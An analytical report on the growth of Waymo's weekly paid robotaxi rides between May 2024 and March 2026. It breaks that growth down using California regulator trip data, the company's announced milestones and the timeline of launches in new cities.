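# How Waymo's weekly paid rides grew from 50,000 in May 2024 to 500,000 in March 2026

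## What the weekly ride figure counts and how it rose

Waymo is an American company that runs driverless taxis. It belongs to Alphabet, the parent company of Google, and grew out of a self-driving car project that Google began in 2009. In May 2024, Waymo reported 50,000 paid rides a week in Phoenix, San Francisco and part of Los Angeles. On March 26, 2026, when it served ten US cities, it reported 500,000 a week.

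Waymo's weekly paid rides rose tenfold in 98 weeks. The increase can be divided by place, into rides added in the three cities where Waymo already operated and rides added in the seven it entered later, or by capacity, into rides from additional cars and additional rides per car. Both divisions rely on the weekly figure, which Waymo publishes on no fixed schedule and which nobody outside the company can check for the country as a whole.

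### What counts as a ride

A paid ride is one completed trip in a Waymo car that the company charges for, however many people are aboard. A family of four going to the airport and a commuter going eight blocks each count as one ride. The figure therefore doesn't measure passengers, distance or fares, and it can move in a different direction from all of them. Hubbard (2026) reports in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* that Waymo's rides in California fell 3% between the second and third quarters of 2026, while the average trip lengthened from 3.93 to 4.25 miles. Together, these figures imply that the total distance passengers traveled rose about 5%.

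Driverless means no human sits behind the wheel. Software steers and brakes, and remote staff can advise the car when it encounters a situation it cannot handle. Such help is fairly rare. Hubbard counts 161,824 stops for remote assistance in California in the third quarter of 2026, about 4 for every 100 rides.

A passenger hails a Waymo much like an Uber, by entering a destination in a phone app, and the company's software matches the request with a car. The trip must start and end in the service area, the mapped zone of a city where Waymo picks up and drops off passengers. In Austin and Atlanta, the service runs through Uber. Passengers may have to wait in line for a car. In *Introducing Waymo Premier*, Waymo (2026) offered its most frequent customers a monthly membership that puts their requests ahead of other people's.

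When Waymo opens in a new city, it usually takes sign-ups and admits people from the list in batches. Until it drops the list, these invited riders are its only customers there. Waymo began admitting riders this way in Denver, San Diego and Tampa after tens of thousands had signed up, according to *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026).

Two more terms belong to the capacity side. The fleet is the set of cars that Waymo has for passenger service. Rides per car per day is the weekly count divided by seven and by the number of cars in the fleet, so that

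weekly paid rides = cars in the fleet × rides per car per day × 7.

Because the equation is true by definition, anyone who knows two of the quantities can work out the third. It leaves out empty miles, which a car drives without a passenger while waiting for a request or heading to a pickup. In Hubbard's figures for the third quarter of 2026, empty miles made up 47.9% of Waymo's California mileage.

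### Where the numbers come from

Only Waymo and Alphabet publish the national ride count, and they do so on no fixed schedule. Waymo's co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, announced 100,000 rides a week on LinkedIn. Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, announced 150,000 on a call with investors and 200,000 on the social network X. Waymo reported "more than 400,000" in a press release about fundraising. The gaps between announcements have ranged from seven weeks to more than nine months.

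These figures are all round, and most are minimums, stated as "more than" a number. When Pichai gave "more than 150,000", the true count could have been 151,000 or 165,000. Waymo does not publish which week it measured or whether that week was typical. Pichai (2026), in *Q1 2026 earnings call*, spoke of 500,000 "fully autonomous rides", while Waymo's announcement a month earlier referred to paid rides. A ride can be autonomous without being paid, but both phrases almost certainly refer to the same 500,000.

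Exact numbers are available only for California, where the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) licenses robotaxi passenger service and publishes quarterly trip reports from Waymo with a total for each month. The total for September 2026 was 1,528,823 driverless rides, which is about 357,000 a week (the total divided by 30 days and multiplied by seven). The same conversion allows any month in California to be compared with the national weekly milestones.

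The CPUC reports cover only California, so they exclude Phoenix and most of the cities that Waymo entered after 2024. They also come out late. On November 25, Hubbard was writing about the quarter that ended on September 30. Waymo's latest filing lists 6,298 census tracts (the small districts that the Census Bureau uses) across 18 counties, but the public version redacts the number of trips in each one. Those numbers would be the most direct way to separate San Francisco's rides from those of Los Angeles.

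The best public source for the size of Waymo's fleet is its safety recall filings. A company that finds a safety defect in its vehicles must file a recall with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) and state how many vehicles it covers. When the defect is in software that every Waymo car runs, that number is the size of the fleet. In the most recent case, Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles because some had entered closed freeway lanes and some had failed to stay stopped for police hand signals (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*).

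A recall filing counts cars, not rides. It may include cars that Waymo uses only for testing, and it does not show which city a car operates in or whether the car was on the road or in a depot on a given day. Because filings follow defects, there can be long gaps between fleet counts.

Alphabet's accounts are close to useless as a fourth source, because Alphabet reports Waymo inside a division named Other Bets, which also sells internet service, and does not publish Waymo's share. According to OODA Loop's *Alphabet’s Waymo Logging 150,000 Robotaxi Rides And 1 Million Miles A Week*, the division had revenue of $388 million in the third quarter of 2024. Hong (2026) reports in *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion* that it had $372 million two years later. Waymo's weekly rides more than tripled between those two quarters while the division's revenue fell, so changes in the rest of Other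 Bets have hidden the taxi business's effect on the total.

### Why "ten cities" depends on who is counting

The ten cities Waymo served in March 2026 are markets, each closer to a metropolitan area than to a city. Levin's *Waymo Has Doubled Its Weekly Ridership In Under A Year* counts three at the beginning of 2025 (Los Angeles, San Francisco and Phoenix) and ten after Waymo started rides in Dallas, Houston, San Antonio and Orlando in February 2026. Waymo added Austin, Atlanta and Miami in between. This count agrees with Waymo's statement in early February 2026 that it was serving six metropolitan areas, and with Pichai's count in April of 11 cities, six of them new in 2026, after Nashville had opened.

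The number of cities Waymo serves depends on how they are counted. When Denver, San Diego and Tampa opened in September 2026, Waymo gave the total as 14. Writing about the same launch in *4 Million Trips Per Month?*, Herger (2026) mentions 13 metropolitan areas and prints a table with 14 rows, but says the number is really 15 because San José, which lies inside the San Francisco area, is a large city in its own right.

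Sources also differ on when to start counting a city. In August 2024 Quartz listed Austin among the places where Waymo's cars were operating, but CNBC's *Waymo reports 250,000 paid robotaxi rides per week in U.S* dates the opening in Austin to March 2025. Waymo adds a city to its total on the day the first invited riders board, when the service there may have a few dozen cars.

None of this changes the ride total, but it does affect how much of the growth "ten cities" can explain. Four of the seven new cities had been open for only about a month when Waymo announced 500,000 weekly rides. The service areas also vary widely in size. According to figures Herger reproduces, by September 2026 the San Francisco service area covered more than 330 square miles, about seven times the city's own land area, while Dallas and Houston had 50 each. Counting cities ignores these differences, as well as any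 growth in areas Waymo already served.

### The milestones

The series begins with 10,000 rides a week in 2023, though the month is uncertain. In a TechCrunch passage that Human Progress reposted, Pichai described the 200,000 weekly rides in February 2025 as a twentyfold rise in two years. That suggests the 10,000 figure dates from about February 2023, but other accounts place it later that year.

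The dates are firmer from May 2024 onward. Quartz confirms the figure of 50,000 weekly rides for that month and Mawakana's post about 100,000, which appeared on August 20. The figures of 150,000 and 250,000 came out with Alphabet's quarterly results, and Fintool's calendar lists the earnings calls for those results on October 29, 2024 and April 24, 2025.

| Date | Paid rides a week | Who gave the figure |
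|---|---|---|
| 2023, month uncertain | 10,000 | Implied by Pichai's later comparison |
| May 9, 2024 | 50,000 | Waymo |
| August 20, 2024 | More than 100,000 | Mawakana, on LinkedIn |
| October 29, 2024 | More than 150,000 | Pichai, on Alphabet's results call |
| February 2025 | More than 200,000 | Pichai, on X |
| April 24, 2025 | More than 250,000 | Alphabet, with its quarterly results |
| December 2025 | 450,000 | Press reports |
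| February 2026 | More than 400,000 | Waymo, in its funding announcement |
| March 26, 2026 | 500,000 | Waymo |

The count seems to fall between the two entries before the last. Press reports in December 2025 put it at 450,000, and two months later Waymo published a figure of "more than 400,000". The two are compatible if Waymo's figure was a cautious minimum, and its funding announcement gives some support to that reading. Waymo (2026) quotes Konstantine Buhler, a partner at the investment firm Sequoia, on the company "tripling its weekly paid rides in just one year". Tripling the 150,000 of late 2024 gives 450,000, while tripling the 200,000 of February 2025 gives 600,000, more than Waymo reported even in March 2026. This is only a hint, because Buhler may have had a different number in mind, such as Waymo's rides per calendar year, which more than tripled in 2025.

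The two figures imply very different growth rates for early 2026. If Waymo was providing 400,000 rides a week in early February, the weekly count rose by 100,000 in about seven weeks, or about 14,000 per week, nearly three times the fastest pace elsewhere in the series. If the count was already 450,000 in December, it took another 12 to 16 weeks to rise by 50,000, or 3,000 to 4,000 per week, which would mean growth was slowing before the 500,000 announcement. Because the evidence is so coarse, it is safer to leave both figures out of the growth rates and measure over the longer period from April 2025 to March 2026.

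Waymo's ride total for 2025 is roughly consistent with growth from 250,000 weekly rides in April 2025 to 500,000 in March 2026. Hong quotes Waymo's figure of 15 million rides for the year, an average of about 288,000 a week. If rides grew evenly through the year, the weekly count should reach that average near the middle of the year. A straight line between the two milestones reaches 288,000 in mid-June, about two weeks early. Both the milestones and the annual total come from Waymo, so their agreement is not independent verification.

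### Closer to a straight line than to steady doubling

Headlines about Waymo tend to report doublings, and by that measure its growth slowed sharply. Weekly paid rides took 103 days, or about 15 weeks, to rise from 50,000 to 100,000. The rise from 100,000 to 200,000 took 24 to 27 weeks, depending on which date in February 2025 one uses, and the rise from 250,000 to 500,000 took 48 weeks.

Growth looks different when measured in rides, because each doubling required adding twice as many weekly rides as the one before. The table below shows the average week-over-week increase in rides and the same growth as a compound percentage.

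| Interval | Weekly rides, start to end | Weeks | Rides added per calendar week | Growth per week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 9 to August 20, 2024 | 50,000 to 100,000 | 14.7 | 3,400 | 4.8% |
| August 20 to October 29, 2024 | 100,000 to 150,000 | 10.0 | 5,000 | 4.1% |
| October 29, 2024 to April 24, 2025 | 150,000 to 250,000 | 25.3 | 4,000 | 2.0% |
| April 24, 2025 to March 26, 2026 | 250,000 to 500,000 | 48.0 | 5,200 | 1.5% |

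As the weekly total grew tenfold, the number of rides added stayed between 3,400 and 5,200 a week. The percentage growth in the last column fell in every interval, to less than a third of its initial value. Steady doubling would have kept that percentage constant and made the number of rides added rise with the total.

If Waymo's weekly paid rides had kept doubling every 14.7 weeks, as they did in the first interval, they would have reached about 5 million by March 2026. If they had kept growing by 3,400 each week, they would have reached about 383,000. The actual figure was 500,000, somewhat above the linear projection and far below the exponential one.

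A stricter test covers only the period after 2024, with the winter of 2024–25 as its base. Between late October and late April, weekly rides rose by about 4,000 each week, or 2.0%. Over another 48 weeks, adding 4,000 a week leads to 440,000, while growing 2.0% a week leads to 659,000. The actual figure of 500,000 is again closer to the linear projection, but the margin is sensitive to rounding. If "more than 150,000" in October 2024 meant 160,000, the projections become 421,000 and 583,000, and the actual figure is about halfway between them. Growth after 2024 was therefore roughly linear with a slight upward bend, but the milestones are too imprecise to show how large the bend was.

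The linear trend does not extend back before 2024. Weekly paid rides grew from 10,000 in 2023 to 50,000 in May 2024, a rise of perhaps 600 to 1,000 each week, depending on which month the 2023 figure is assigned to. The weekly count then rose more in the 15 weeks after May 9, 2024 than in the whole preceding year.

The pattern of growth is weak evidence about its cause. Rides would be expected to grow by a fixed percentage if existing riders brought in new ones, because a larger service would then grow faster. Growth by a fixed number is more consistent with Waymo depending on something that arrives at a steady rate, such as finished cars. But several uneven causes could also add up to a straight line by accident, and nine round numbers are not enough to rule that out.

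### The one-million target and the latest count

Waymo (2025) wrote in its review of that year that it had been giving more than 1 million rides a month since the spring and was on a path to reach 1 million a week by the end of 2026. Levin reports that one of Waymo's chief executives gave Bloomberg the same target around the time of the March announcement. In May the Miami Herald still reported that Waymo was giving 500,000 trips a week and aiming for a million.

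To reach its target of 1 million weekly rides by December 31, 2026, Waymo had to double its weekly total from 500,000 in the 40 weeks after March 26. That required an average increase of 12,500 weekly rides each week, 2.4 times the average over the previous 48 weeks.

No higher national figure has come out since. Pichai (2026) gave no ride count in July in *Q2 2026 earnings call*, and FutureSearch, an automated forecasting service, found none in Alphabet's October call. At the end of October, Hong was still using the 400,000 figure from February. In the latest statement, reported on November 19 by Popa (2026) in *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions*, Waymo put its service at more than half a million trips a week on surface streets. By then, the company had stopped freeway rides in every city.

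The national total was probably above 500,000 in early autumn 2026, though no public record shows by how much. Waymo's wording is a poor guide to growth over those eight months, because the company has repeated a minimum figure before while the actual number changed. It reported driving more than 1 million miles a week both in October 2024, with 150,000 rides, and in February 2025, with 200,000. Between April 2025 and February 2026, it also went more than nine months between official ride counts while adding at least 150,000 rides a week. California's count was about 8% higher in September 2026 than at its April peak, and Waymo opened several cities over the same months.

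The weekly count on November 19 was probably also below the old trend. If Waymo had kept adding 5,200 rides a week, its average pace in the year before March 2026, the count would have reached about 677,000 by then, and Waymo would have had little reason to describe that as half a million. Even from 677,000, it would have had to add about 54,000 rides a week, more than ten times that pace, to reach 1 million by December 31.

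## San Francisco and Los Angeles: where most of the added rides came from

Waymo's weekly paid rides in California rose from about 32,000 in May 2024 to about 308,000 in March 2026. That gain of about 275,000 is 61% of the 450,000 weekly rides Waymo added nationwide. All of it came from the San Francisco Bay Area and Los Angeles County, where Waymo already operated in May 2024. San Diego, its third market in the state, didn't open to paying passengers until September 2026.

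### California's share of the increase

For California's paid program, the CPUC's *AV Program Quarterly Reporting* page lists only Waymo and Cruise, a robotaxi business owned by General Motors. Cruise's last filing covers the summer of 2024.

Platform Aeronaut's table lists Waymo's monthly trip totals from December 2023 to June 2026, and *Visualizing Waymo’s Rise In Ridership* covers the four months before that. Together, the tables give 13,790,147 trips from August 2023 to December 2025, the same total as in *Millions of Trips, “Waymo” Empty Miles* (Abdelhalim, 2026), which is based on the filings. This match makes copying errors unlikely, but all three compilations depend on Waymo's own reports.

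By the same conversion as before, California's 143,621 trips in May 2024 come to about 32,400 a week (143,621 ÷ 31 × 7), and its 1,363,071 trips in March 2026 come to about 307,800. The conversion matters most in February 2026, when the weekly rate rose 2% from January but the monthly total fell 8%, from 1,322,995 trips to 1,220,485. The total fell because February had three fewer days.

| Month | California trips | California rides a week | National milestone | California's share |
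|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | 92,002 | 21,500 | 50,000 (May 9) | 43% |
| May 2024 | 143,621 | 32,400 | 50,000 (May 9) | 65% |
| August 2024 | 312,245 | 70,500 | 100,000 | 71% |
| October 2024 | 453,478 | 102,400 | 150,000 | 68% |
| February 2025 | 559,569 | 139,900 | 200,000 | 70% |
| April 2025 | 776,058 | 181,100 | 250,000 | 72% |
| December 2025 | 1,257,187 | 283,900 | 450,000 (press reports) | 63% |
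| March 2026 | 1,363,071 | 307,800 | 500,000 | 62% |

The first milestone appears twice because Waymo announced it on May 9, 2024 without saying which week it had measured, and California's weekly rate rose by half between April and May. California supplied 61% of the rides Waymo added up to March 2026 if May is the base, and 64% if April is. The announced figure must describe late April or the first days of May, so the true share is probably between the two.

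California's weekly rides grew about as fast as those in the rest of the country, or faster, depending on the starting month. Measured from May, they rose 9.5-fold in California and 10.9-fold elsewhere. Measured from April, they rose 14-fold in California and just under 7-fold elsewhere. California accounted for perhaps half to two-thirds of Waymo's rides at the start of the period and a little over 60% at the end.

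California accounted for 76% of the weekly rides Waymo added between May and August 2024, 74% between August 2024 and April 2025, and only 51% between April 2025 and March 2026. Growth in California slowed only slightly, with 111,000 weekly rides added in the eight months to April 2025 and 127,000 in the following 11 months. Over the same two periods, the number added in the rest of the country rose from 39,000 to 123,000.

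California's monthly totals for 2025 add up to 10.5 million trips, 70% of the 15 million rides Waymo reported nationally for the year. Comparing full-year totals avoids having to match a month to a round number.

California's figures suggest that Waymo was already giving about 450,000 rides a week in December 2025, as press reports said, although the company claimed only "more than 400,000" in early February 2026. If the February total had been just 400,000, rides outside California would have had to grow from about 100,000 a week to 192,000 by late March. That would mean nearly doubling in seven weeks, while four of the cities there were only just opening. If the December total was 450,000, rides outside California grew from about 166,000 a week then to 192,000 in March, which is much more plausible. Liedtke still reported "more than 400,000" in *Waymo’s robotaxis now being dispatched in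 10 major U.S. markets* when those four cities opened, but Waymo had probably passed that number months earlier.

On August 6, 2024, Waymo reported "well over 50,000 paid rides per week" across three cities in *Expanding destinations for San Francisco and Los Angeles riders*. California alone had averaged 56,600 a week in July.

### How far the split can be trusted

Waymo's trip reports to the CPUC include some free trips, while its national milestones count paid rides. According to Robotaxi Tracker's *Waymo 2025 deployment data*, the share of California trips with a fare fell from 96.1% in the first quarter of 2025 to 95.5% in the fourth. Some of the free trips may have been taken by employees' guests, whose trips the CPUC also requires Waymo to report. If 4.5% of trips were free in March 2026, California had about 294,000 paid rides a week, or 59% of the national count. With a similar deduction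 at the start of the period, California accounts for 58% to 61% of the increase, about three points lower than the unadjusted range.

Platform Aeronaut marks the totals for early 2026 as partial, because Waymo also filed under the CPUC's pilot program in the first quarter and redacted the trip totals in that filing. The gap is probably small, since the pilot filing has 66,689 rows of data and the main one has 9.6 million. Companies in the pilot program also can't charge fares, so a count of paid rides should exclude those trips anyway.

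A larger gap is that Waymo's redactions keep outsiders from dividing the state's total between San Francisco and Los Angeles. What remains is a handful of clues:

- In June 2024 Waymo (2024) claimed "tens of thousands of weekly trips" in San Francisco, so at least 20,000. The whole state averaged 44,100 that month, which makes San Francisco's share at least 45%.
- When it opened Los Angeles to everyone in November 2024, Waymo (2024) put paid trips there so far in the "hundreds of thousands". California had about 1.9 million trips from March to October, so Los Angeles had supplied a tenth of them at the very least.
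- In 2025, according to Teslarati, CPUC data obtained by the San Francisco Examiner tied 875 of Waymo's 1,429 California cars to a San Francisco depot. That is 61%.

California's weekly rate also fell by 31% in June 2025, when protests led Waymo to suspend service in Los Angeles, but the company halted part of its San Francisco service as well. San Francisco probably had more rides than Los Angeles through 2025, perhaps by about three to two if cars in both places averaged the same number of rides. There is no comparable evidence for March 2026, so that ratio shouldn't be used to divide the 275,000 added rides.

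### What opened, and when the rides came

A robotaxi company needs two approvals to charge for rides in a new part of California. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether the cars are safe to drive there. The CPUC then reviews the company's plan for protecting passengers and decides whether it may collect fares. The CPUC gave Waymo permission to charge for rides in San Francisco on August 10, 2023 and in Los Angeles on March 1, 2024. The Los Angeles Department of Transportation and San Mateo County were among five local bodies that protested the second request, according to CPUC (2024).

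Those permits are most clearly tied to the growth, because Waymo could not have sold rides in either place without them. The Los Angeles permit matters more here because Waymo began commercial service there in March 2024, so nearly all of its Los Angeles rides in March 2026 were added during the period. But a permit only determines where Waymo may sell rides, so it can't explain why weekly rides rose quickly in one month and slowly in another.

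Cruise took its cars off San Francisco's streets in late 2023, after an accident involving a pedestrian. This was too early to be part of Waymo's tenfold rise, but it may have contributed to it. InsideEVs' *Anyone Can Hail A Waymo Robotaxi In San Francisco Now* describes Waymo's waiting list as the only option left for residents who wanted a driverless taxi. Waymo's trips barely changed at first, from 56,499 in October 2023 to 56,905 in November, then rose to 72,595 in December. An immediate jump was unlikely because Waymo decided how many people came off its list. Some of Cruise's customers presumably joined that list and rode with Waymo later, but no public record identifies them.

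California's weekly rate had its largest percentage increase of the period in May 2024, when it rose 51%. Abdelhalim notes monthly growth as high as 50% in mid-2024 and associates it with the expansion into Los Angeles and the end of San Francisco's waiting list. The Los Angeles expansion fits the timing better, because the fastest month was already over when San Francisco's list ended on June 25, as Axios' *Waymo opens driverless car services to anyone in San Francisco* (2024) confirms. Abdelhalim marks the milestones on a chart of monthly trips but doesn't test whether they caused the growth.

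Each gain in the table below is the change in California's weekly rate from the previous month. The first column of gains is for the last full month before the event, and the second is for the first full month after it.

| Event | Date | Gain before | Gain after |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco opens to everyone | June 25, 2024 | +11,000 | +12,600 |
| Daly City, Broadmoor and Colma open; Los Angeles area grows | August 6–7, 2024 | +12,600 | +12,100 |
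| Los Angeles opens to everyone | November 12, 2024 | +19,800 | +4,700 |
| First riders in Silicon Valley | March 11, 2025 | +15,600 | +21,200 |
| Further Peninsula towns open; Los Angeles area grows | June 17–18, 2025 | +16,600 | +39,800 |
| Service reaches San José and its airport | November 2025 | +37,800 | −13,300 |
| First riders at San Francisco airport | January 2026 | −13,300 | +6,400 |

There is little sign that rides surged when Waymo dropped its waiting lists. Nearly 300,000 people had signed up for San Francisco's list by then, but growth in the following month was only slightly faster than before. In Los Angeles, growth slowed sharply after the opening, even though Liedtke (2024) puts that waiting list above 300,000. The slowdown may be partly seasonal, because California's weekly rate was weak in December of both 2024 and 2025. The large gain after June 2025 is mostly recovery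 from the suspension that month.

A likely explanation is that the supply of cars limited rides more than the waitlists did. Waymo let people in as it had cars for them. In August 2024 it described its approach in Los Angeles as "scaling deliberately to align our vehicle supply with rider demand". Under such a policy, the company drops the waitlist once it has enough cars to do without one, so the opening comes at the end of a period of growth in capacity. Waymo reported "incredible demand from locals and visitors alike" in San Francisco after dropping the waitlist there, but rides could still grow only as fast as the company added cars or got more rides out of each one.

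The effect of extending the service area is harder to judge, because Waymo added territory in small pieces and often opened it to only a few riders at first. The August 2024 extension brought San Francisco's service to its first towns on the Peninsula, the suburbs south of the city, and increased the service area to 55 square miles in the Bay Area and 79 in Los Angeles. In March 2025, Waymo opened a separate 27-square-mile zone in Silicon Valley. According to the Mountain View Voice, only select customers living in that area could ride. Waymo told customers in *New Silicon Valley service area* (2025) that it was adding riders gradually. A few invited riders in Mountain View and Palo Alto probably did not produce much of the 21,200 weekly rides that California gained in April.

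By June 2025 the two service areas covered 250 square miles, according to Axios' *Waymo grows Bay Area and LA service zones* (2025). Between August 2024 and August 2025, the area grew from 134 to 250 square miles, or 1.9-fold, while weekly rides grew 2.8-fold, so rides per square mile rose by roughly half. The added territory was largely suburban and probably produced fewer rides per square mile than central San Francisco, so ride density in the original areas probably rose even more. At least a good part of California's growth that year came from streets Waymo already served.

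In November 2025, Waymo opened service across the whole Peninsula from San Francisco to San José, began curbside service at San José's airport, and offered its first freeway rides to the public (Waymo, *Taking riders further, safely with freeways*, 2025). KQED's *Waymo Expands Service to Bay Area Freeways and San José Airport* puts the new Bay Area total at more than 260 square miles, open at first to select riders. Service to San Francisco's airport followed in January 2026, again for a limited group. Waymo (2026) called the airport one of its riders' most requested features, but pickups were at the Rental Car Center, a short train ride from the terminals.

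Service at the San José and San Francisco airports has had no visible effect on the monthly totals. Waymo notified the CPUC on September 15, 2025 that it had San José airport's authorization (Waymo, 2025), and nine days later that it had San Francisco's (Waymo, 2025). Weekly rides were growing rapidly at the time, but airport passengers did not contribute to that growth because service at the first of the two airports was still about two months away.

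The largest increase in the series came that autumn, when California's weekly rate rose from 198,900 in August 2025 to 297,100 in November. That increase of 98,000 is more than a third of what the state added between May 2024 and March 2026. Over three-quarters of the increase came by the end of October, after the June extensions and before the November one. Some of it was delayed recovery. Hubbard cites an analysis by Matthew Raifman that found the Los Angeles protests depressed ridership until September. But the weekly rate had already returned to its May level in August, so the rest was new growth in an area that Waymo had opened months earlier. That timing fits a larger fleet better than it fits the opening of any new area.

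### The slowdown of early 2026

After that burst, growth in California slowed almost to a stop. CPUC totals show that the state gained about 14,800 weekly rides in January 2026, 6,400 in February and 2,700 in March. Business Insider's *Waymo's Bumpy Month* (2026) reported the same January and March figures from an analysis by *The Driverless Digest*, an industry newsletter.

The change was less sudden than it looks from the monthly figures. California's weekly rate fell by 13,300 in December 2025, and January's gain did little more than make up for that. In the four months after November, the state added only 10,600 weekly rides, compared with 42,400 in the same four months a year earlier, when the base was less than half as large. The slowdown had therefore begun by December, and winter weakness alone can't account for it.

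Slower growth in demand is one possible explanation, but later figures are evidence against full saturation, in which most people in San Francisco and Los Angeles who wanted to ride in a Waymo at its prices and waiting times were already doing so. In April the weekly rate rose by 22,600 to about 330,400, one of the larger gains in the series. After a fall that began in early summer and lasted into August, it reached about 357,000 in September. Annual growth did slow. The September 2026 rate was 50% above that of September 2025, which had been 187% above that of September 2024. Hubbard, recounting the earlier debate, notes that Raifman agreed the curve was flattening but didn't attribute this to demand alone.

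Business Insider offered another explanation, that Waymo was putting its resources into other regions. The timing fits, because Waymo opened four cities in February 2026 and each needed cars before it could give many rides. But if Waymo had moved much of its capacity out of California, rides elsewhere would probably have grown faster. Instead, growth in the rest of the country slowed from roughly 12,000 weekly rides a month between April and December 2025 to about 9,000 a month between December and March. The ride counts therefore don't support the explanation, but they don't refute it either, because the figures rely on the press reports of 450,000 weekly rides and cars sent to a city with only a few invited riders would add few rides at first.

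The remaining possible explanation is a shortage of territory. According to CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis*, Waymo's permit before November 21, 2025 covered only the Peninsula and San José in the north and mainly the city of Los Angeles in the south. The DMV then approved the entire Bay Area, Sacramento and nearly all of Southern California. Waymo still needed the CPUC's approval to charge for rides in the new territory, and the CPUC took far longer than it had for the previous two extensions. The dates below come from the CPUC's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026).

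| Territory | DMV approval | Request to CPUC | CPUC approval | Days from request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles and more of the Peninsula | January 11, 2024 | January 19, 2024 | March 1, 2024 | 42 |
| San José and more of the Peninsula | March 17, 2025 | March 26, 2025 | May 19, 2025 | 54 |
| Larger areas of Northern and Southern California | November 21, 2025 | January 28, 2026 | August 14, 2026 | 198 |

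The CPUC approved the 2025 request after receiving 23 letters of support and no protests (*Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0003*, 2025). In 2026, San Diego's public transit agency and its taxicab committee objected. The agency feared that stalled cars would block buses and trolleys, citing the San Francisco power outage of December 2025, and wanted local governments to have a say. The CPUC's staff concluded that these objections concerned state policy, which the commission had already settled and staff had no authority to reopen.

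The protests seem to account for only part of the delay. By late February, the CPUC's *Status of All Advice Letters* page showed that staff had extended their review to June 27. On May 1, staff asked Waymo how it kept unaccompanied children out of its cars and how it protected riders during a major disruption. Waymo answered on May 15, nobody protested the answer, and the CPUC approved the request three months later. Waymo had also taken 68 days after the DMV's decision to send its request to the CPUC, compared with eight days in 2024 and nine in 2025.

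Ars Technica's *Free Waymo rides in California?* (2026) described the decision pending in July as holding the company back. While it was pending, Waymo could not enter the new territory or charge California passengers for rides in the Ojai, a new electric van built by the Chinese carmaker Zeekr that had started picking up riders in June.

The CPUC's delay had almost no effect on first-quarter rides or on the tenfold rise. If the commission had acted in 54 days, as it did in 2025, it would have approved the request on March 23, three days before Waymo announced 500,000 weekly rides. The older boundaries could have limited growth more, but Waymo had not used up the territory inside them. It waited about six months after the 2025 permit before taking riders to San José, and in May 2026, still without the new permit, it announced another extension in the Bay Area. If Waymo had been short of territory,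 it would probably have opened these areas sooner.

The more plausible causes are therefore slower growth in demand and a shift of cars to other states, but trip totals alone can't distinguish between them. If cars had moved to other states, the California fleet would have shrunk or stopped growing, whereas slower demand would have meant fewer rides per car.

The trip data since the August approval don't establish the value of the extra territory either. September's total was a record, and San Diego opened that month. But Waymo had resumed freeway driving at the end of July after a pause of more than two months, and the company said expansion would be gradual, according to Engadget's *Waymo receives permission to offer rides in Sacramento and San Diego*. The number of census tracts in Waymo's filing more than tripled, from 1,796, but Hubbard treats this as a statement of intent. Kelety (2026),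 in *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, reported on November 17 that the DMV had banned Waymo's freeway driving, but the latest trip data end before the ban.

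## Phoenix and the seven new cities: what each could have added

Waymo gave about 192,000 paid rides a week outside California in March 2026 (500,000 nationally minus 308,000 in California). These rides came from Phoenix and seven newer cities. In May 2024, Phoenix supplied all of Waymo's paid rides outside California, between 18,000 and 29,000 a week. Waymo opened in the other seven cities between March 2025 and February 2026: Austin, Dallas, Houston and San Antonio in Texas, Atlanta in Georgia, and Miami and Orlando in Florida.

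No agency in Arizona, Texas, Georgia or Florida publishes monthly trip counts as the CPUC does, so any division of the 192,000 rides among the cities is an estimate. The useful evidence is when service opened in each city, how many cars ran there and how many miles they drove.

### The five stages of a launch

Waymo starts in a new city by manually driving cars through the streets to map lanes, curbs and signals in detail. It then turns on the software, with an employee behind the wheel ready to take over. Waymo needs few cars at this point. The Independent reported that it sent around a dozen each to Denver and Seattle in 2025.

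These supervised drives are mainly for comparing the software's driving in the new city with a proven baseline. According to Waymo's *Safe, Routine, Ready* (2025), the company also looks for local peculiarities and adjusts the software where needed. In Miami this took about a year and included driving in heavy rain, according to CBS News' *Waymo begins much-anticipated service in South Florida* (2026).

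Next, Waymo takes the human out of the driver's seat and lets only its own employees ride. Wessling (2025) reported in *Waymo launching driverless robotaxis in 5 more cities* that Miami reached this stage on November 18, 2025, and that Dallas, Houston, San Antonio and Orlando were to follow within weeks. A city at this stage uses cars but adds no paid rides. Paid rides begin when Waymo admits invited riders, and the last step is to open the service to everyone.

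| City | Driverless trips for employees | First public service | Open to everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Austin | 2024 | March 2025, through Uber | March 2025, through Uber |
| Atlanta | Before June 2025 | June 2025, through Uber | June 2025, through Uber |
| Miami | November 18, 2025 | January 22, 2026 | April 15, 2026 |
| Orlando | After November 18, 2025 | February 24, 2026 | April 15, 2026 |
| Dallas | After November 18, 2025 | February 24, 2026 | August 4, 2026 |
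| Houston | After November 18, 2025 | February 24, 2026 | August 20, 2026 |
| San Antonio | After November 18, 2025 | February 24, 2026 | October 14, 2026 |

When Waymo announced 500,000 weekly rides on March 26, 2026, its service was open to everyone in only two of the seven new cities, Austin and Atlanta, where customers had to book through Uber. Waymo had been serving invited riders in Miami for nine weeks and in the other four cities for 30 days.

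The invitation stage lasted 50 days in Orlando, 83 in Miami, 161 in Dallas, 177 in Houston and 232 in San Antonio. *From the road* (Waymo, 2026) announced on October 14 that San Antonio was open to everyone. San Diego and Tampa opened fully the same day, 43 days after taking their first riders. All three cities had some of Waymo's smallest fleets, so a shortage of cars doesn't by itself explain why San Antonio took longer.

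### Why Texas, Georgia and Florida

Texas required little of driverless car companies throughout the tenfold rise. A car had to have cameras and insurance and be able to follow traffic laws, according to Insurance Journal's *Tesla Reveals Its Texas Robotaxi Fleet Is Dwarfed by Waymo’s* (2026). Waymo needed no approvals like the two it must get in California. City councils could not block it either, because Texas cities have no power to regulate driverless cars, as the City of Austin's *Autonomous Vehicles* page explains.

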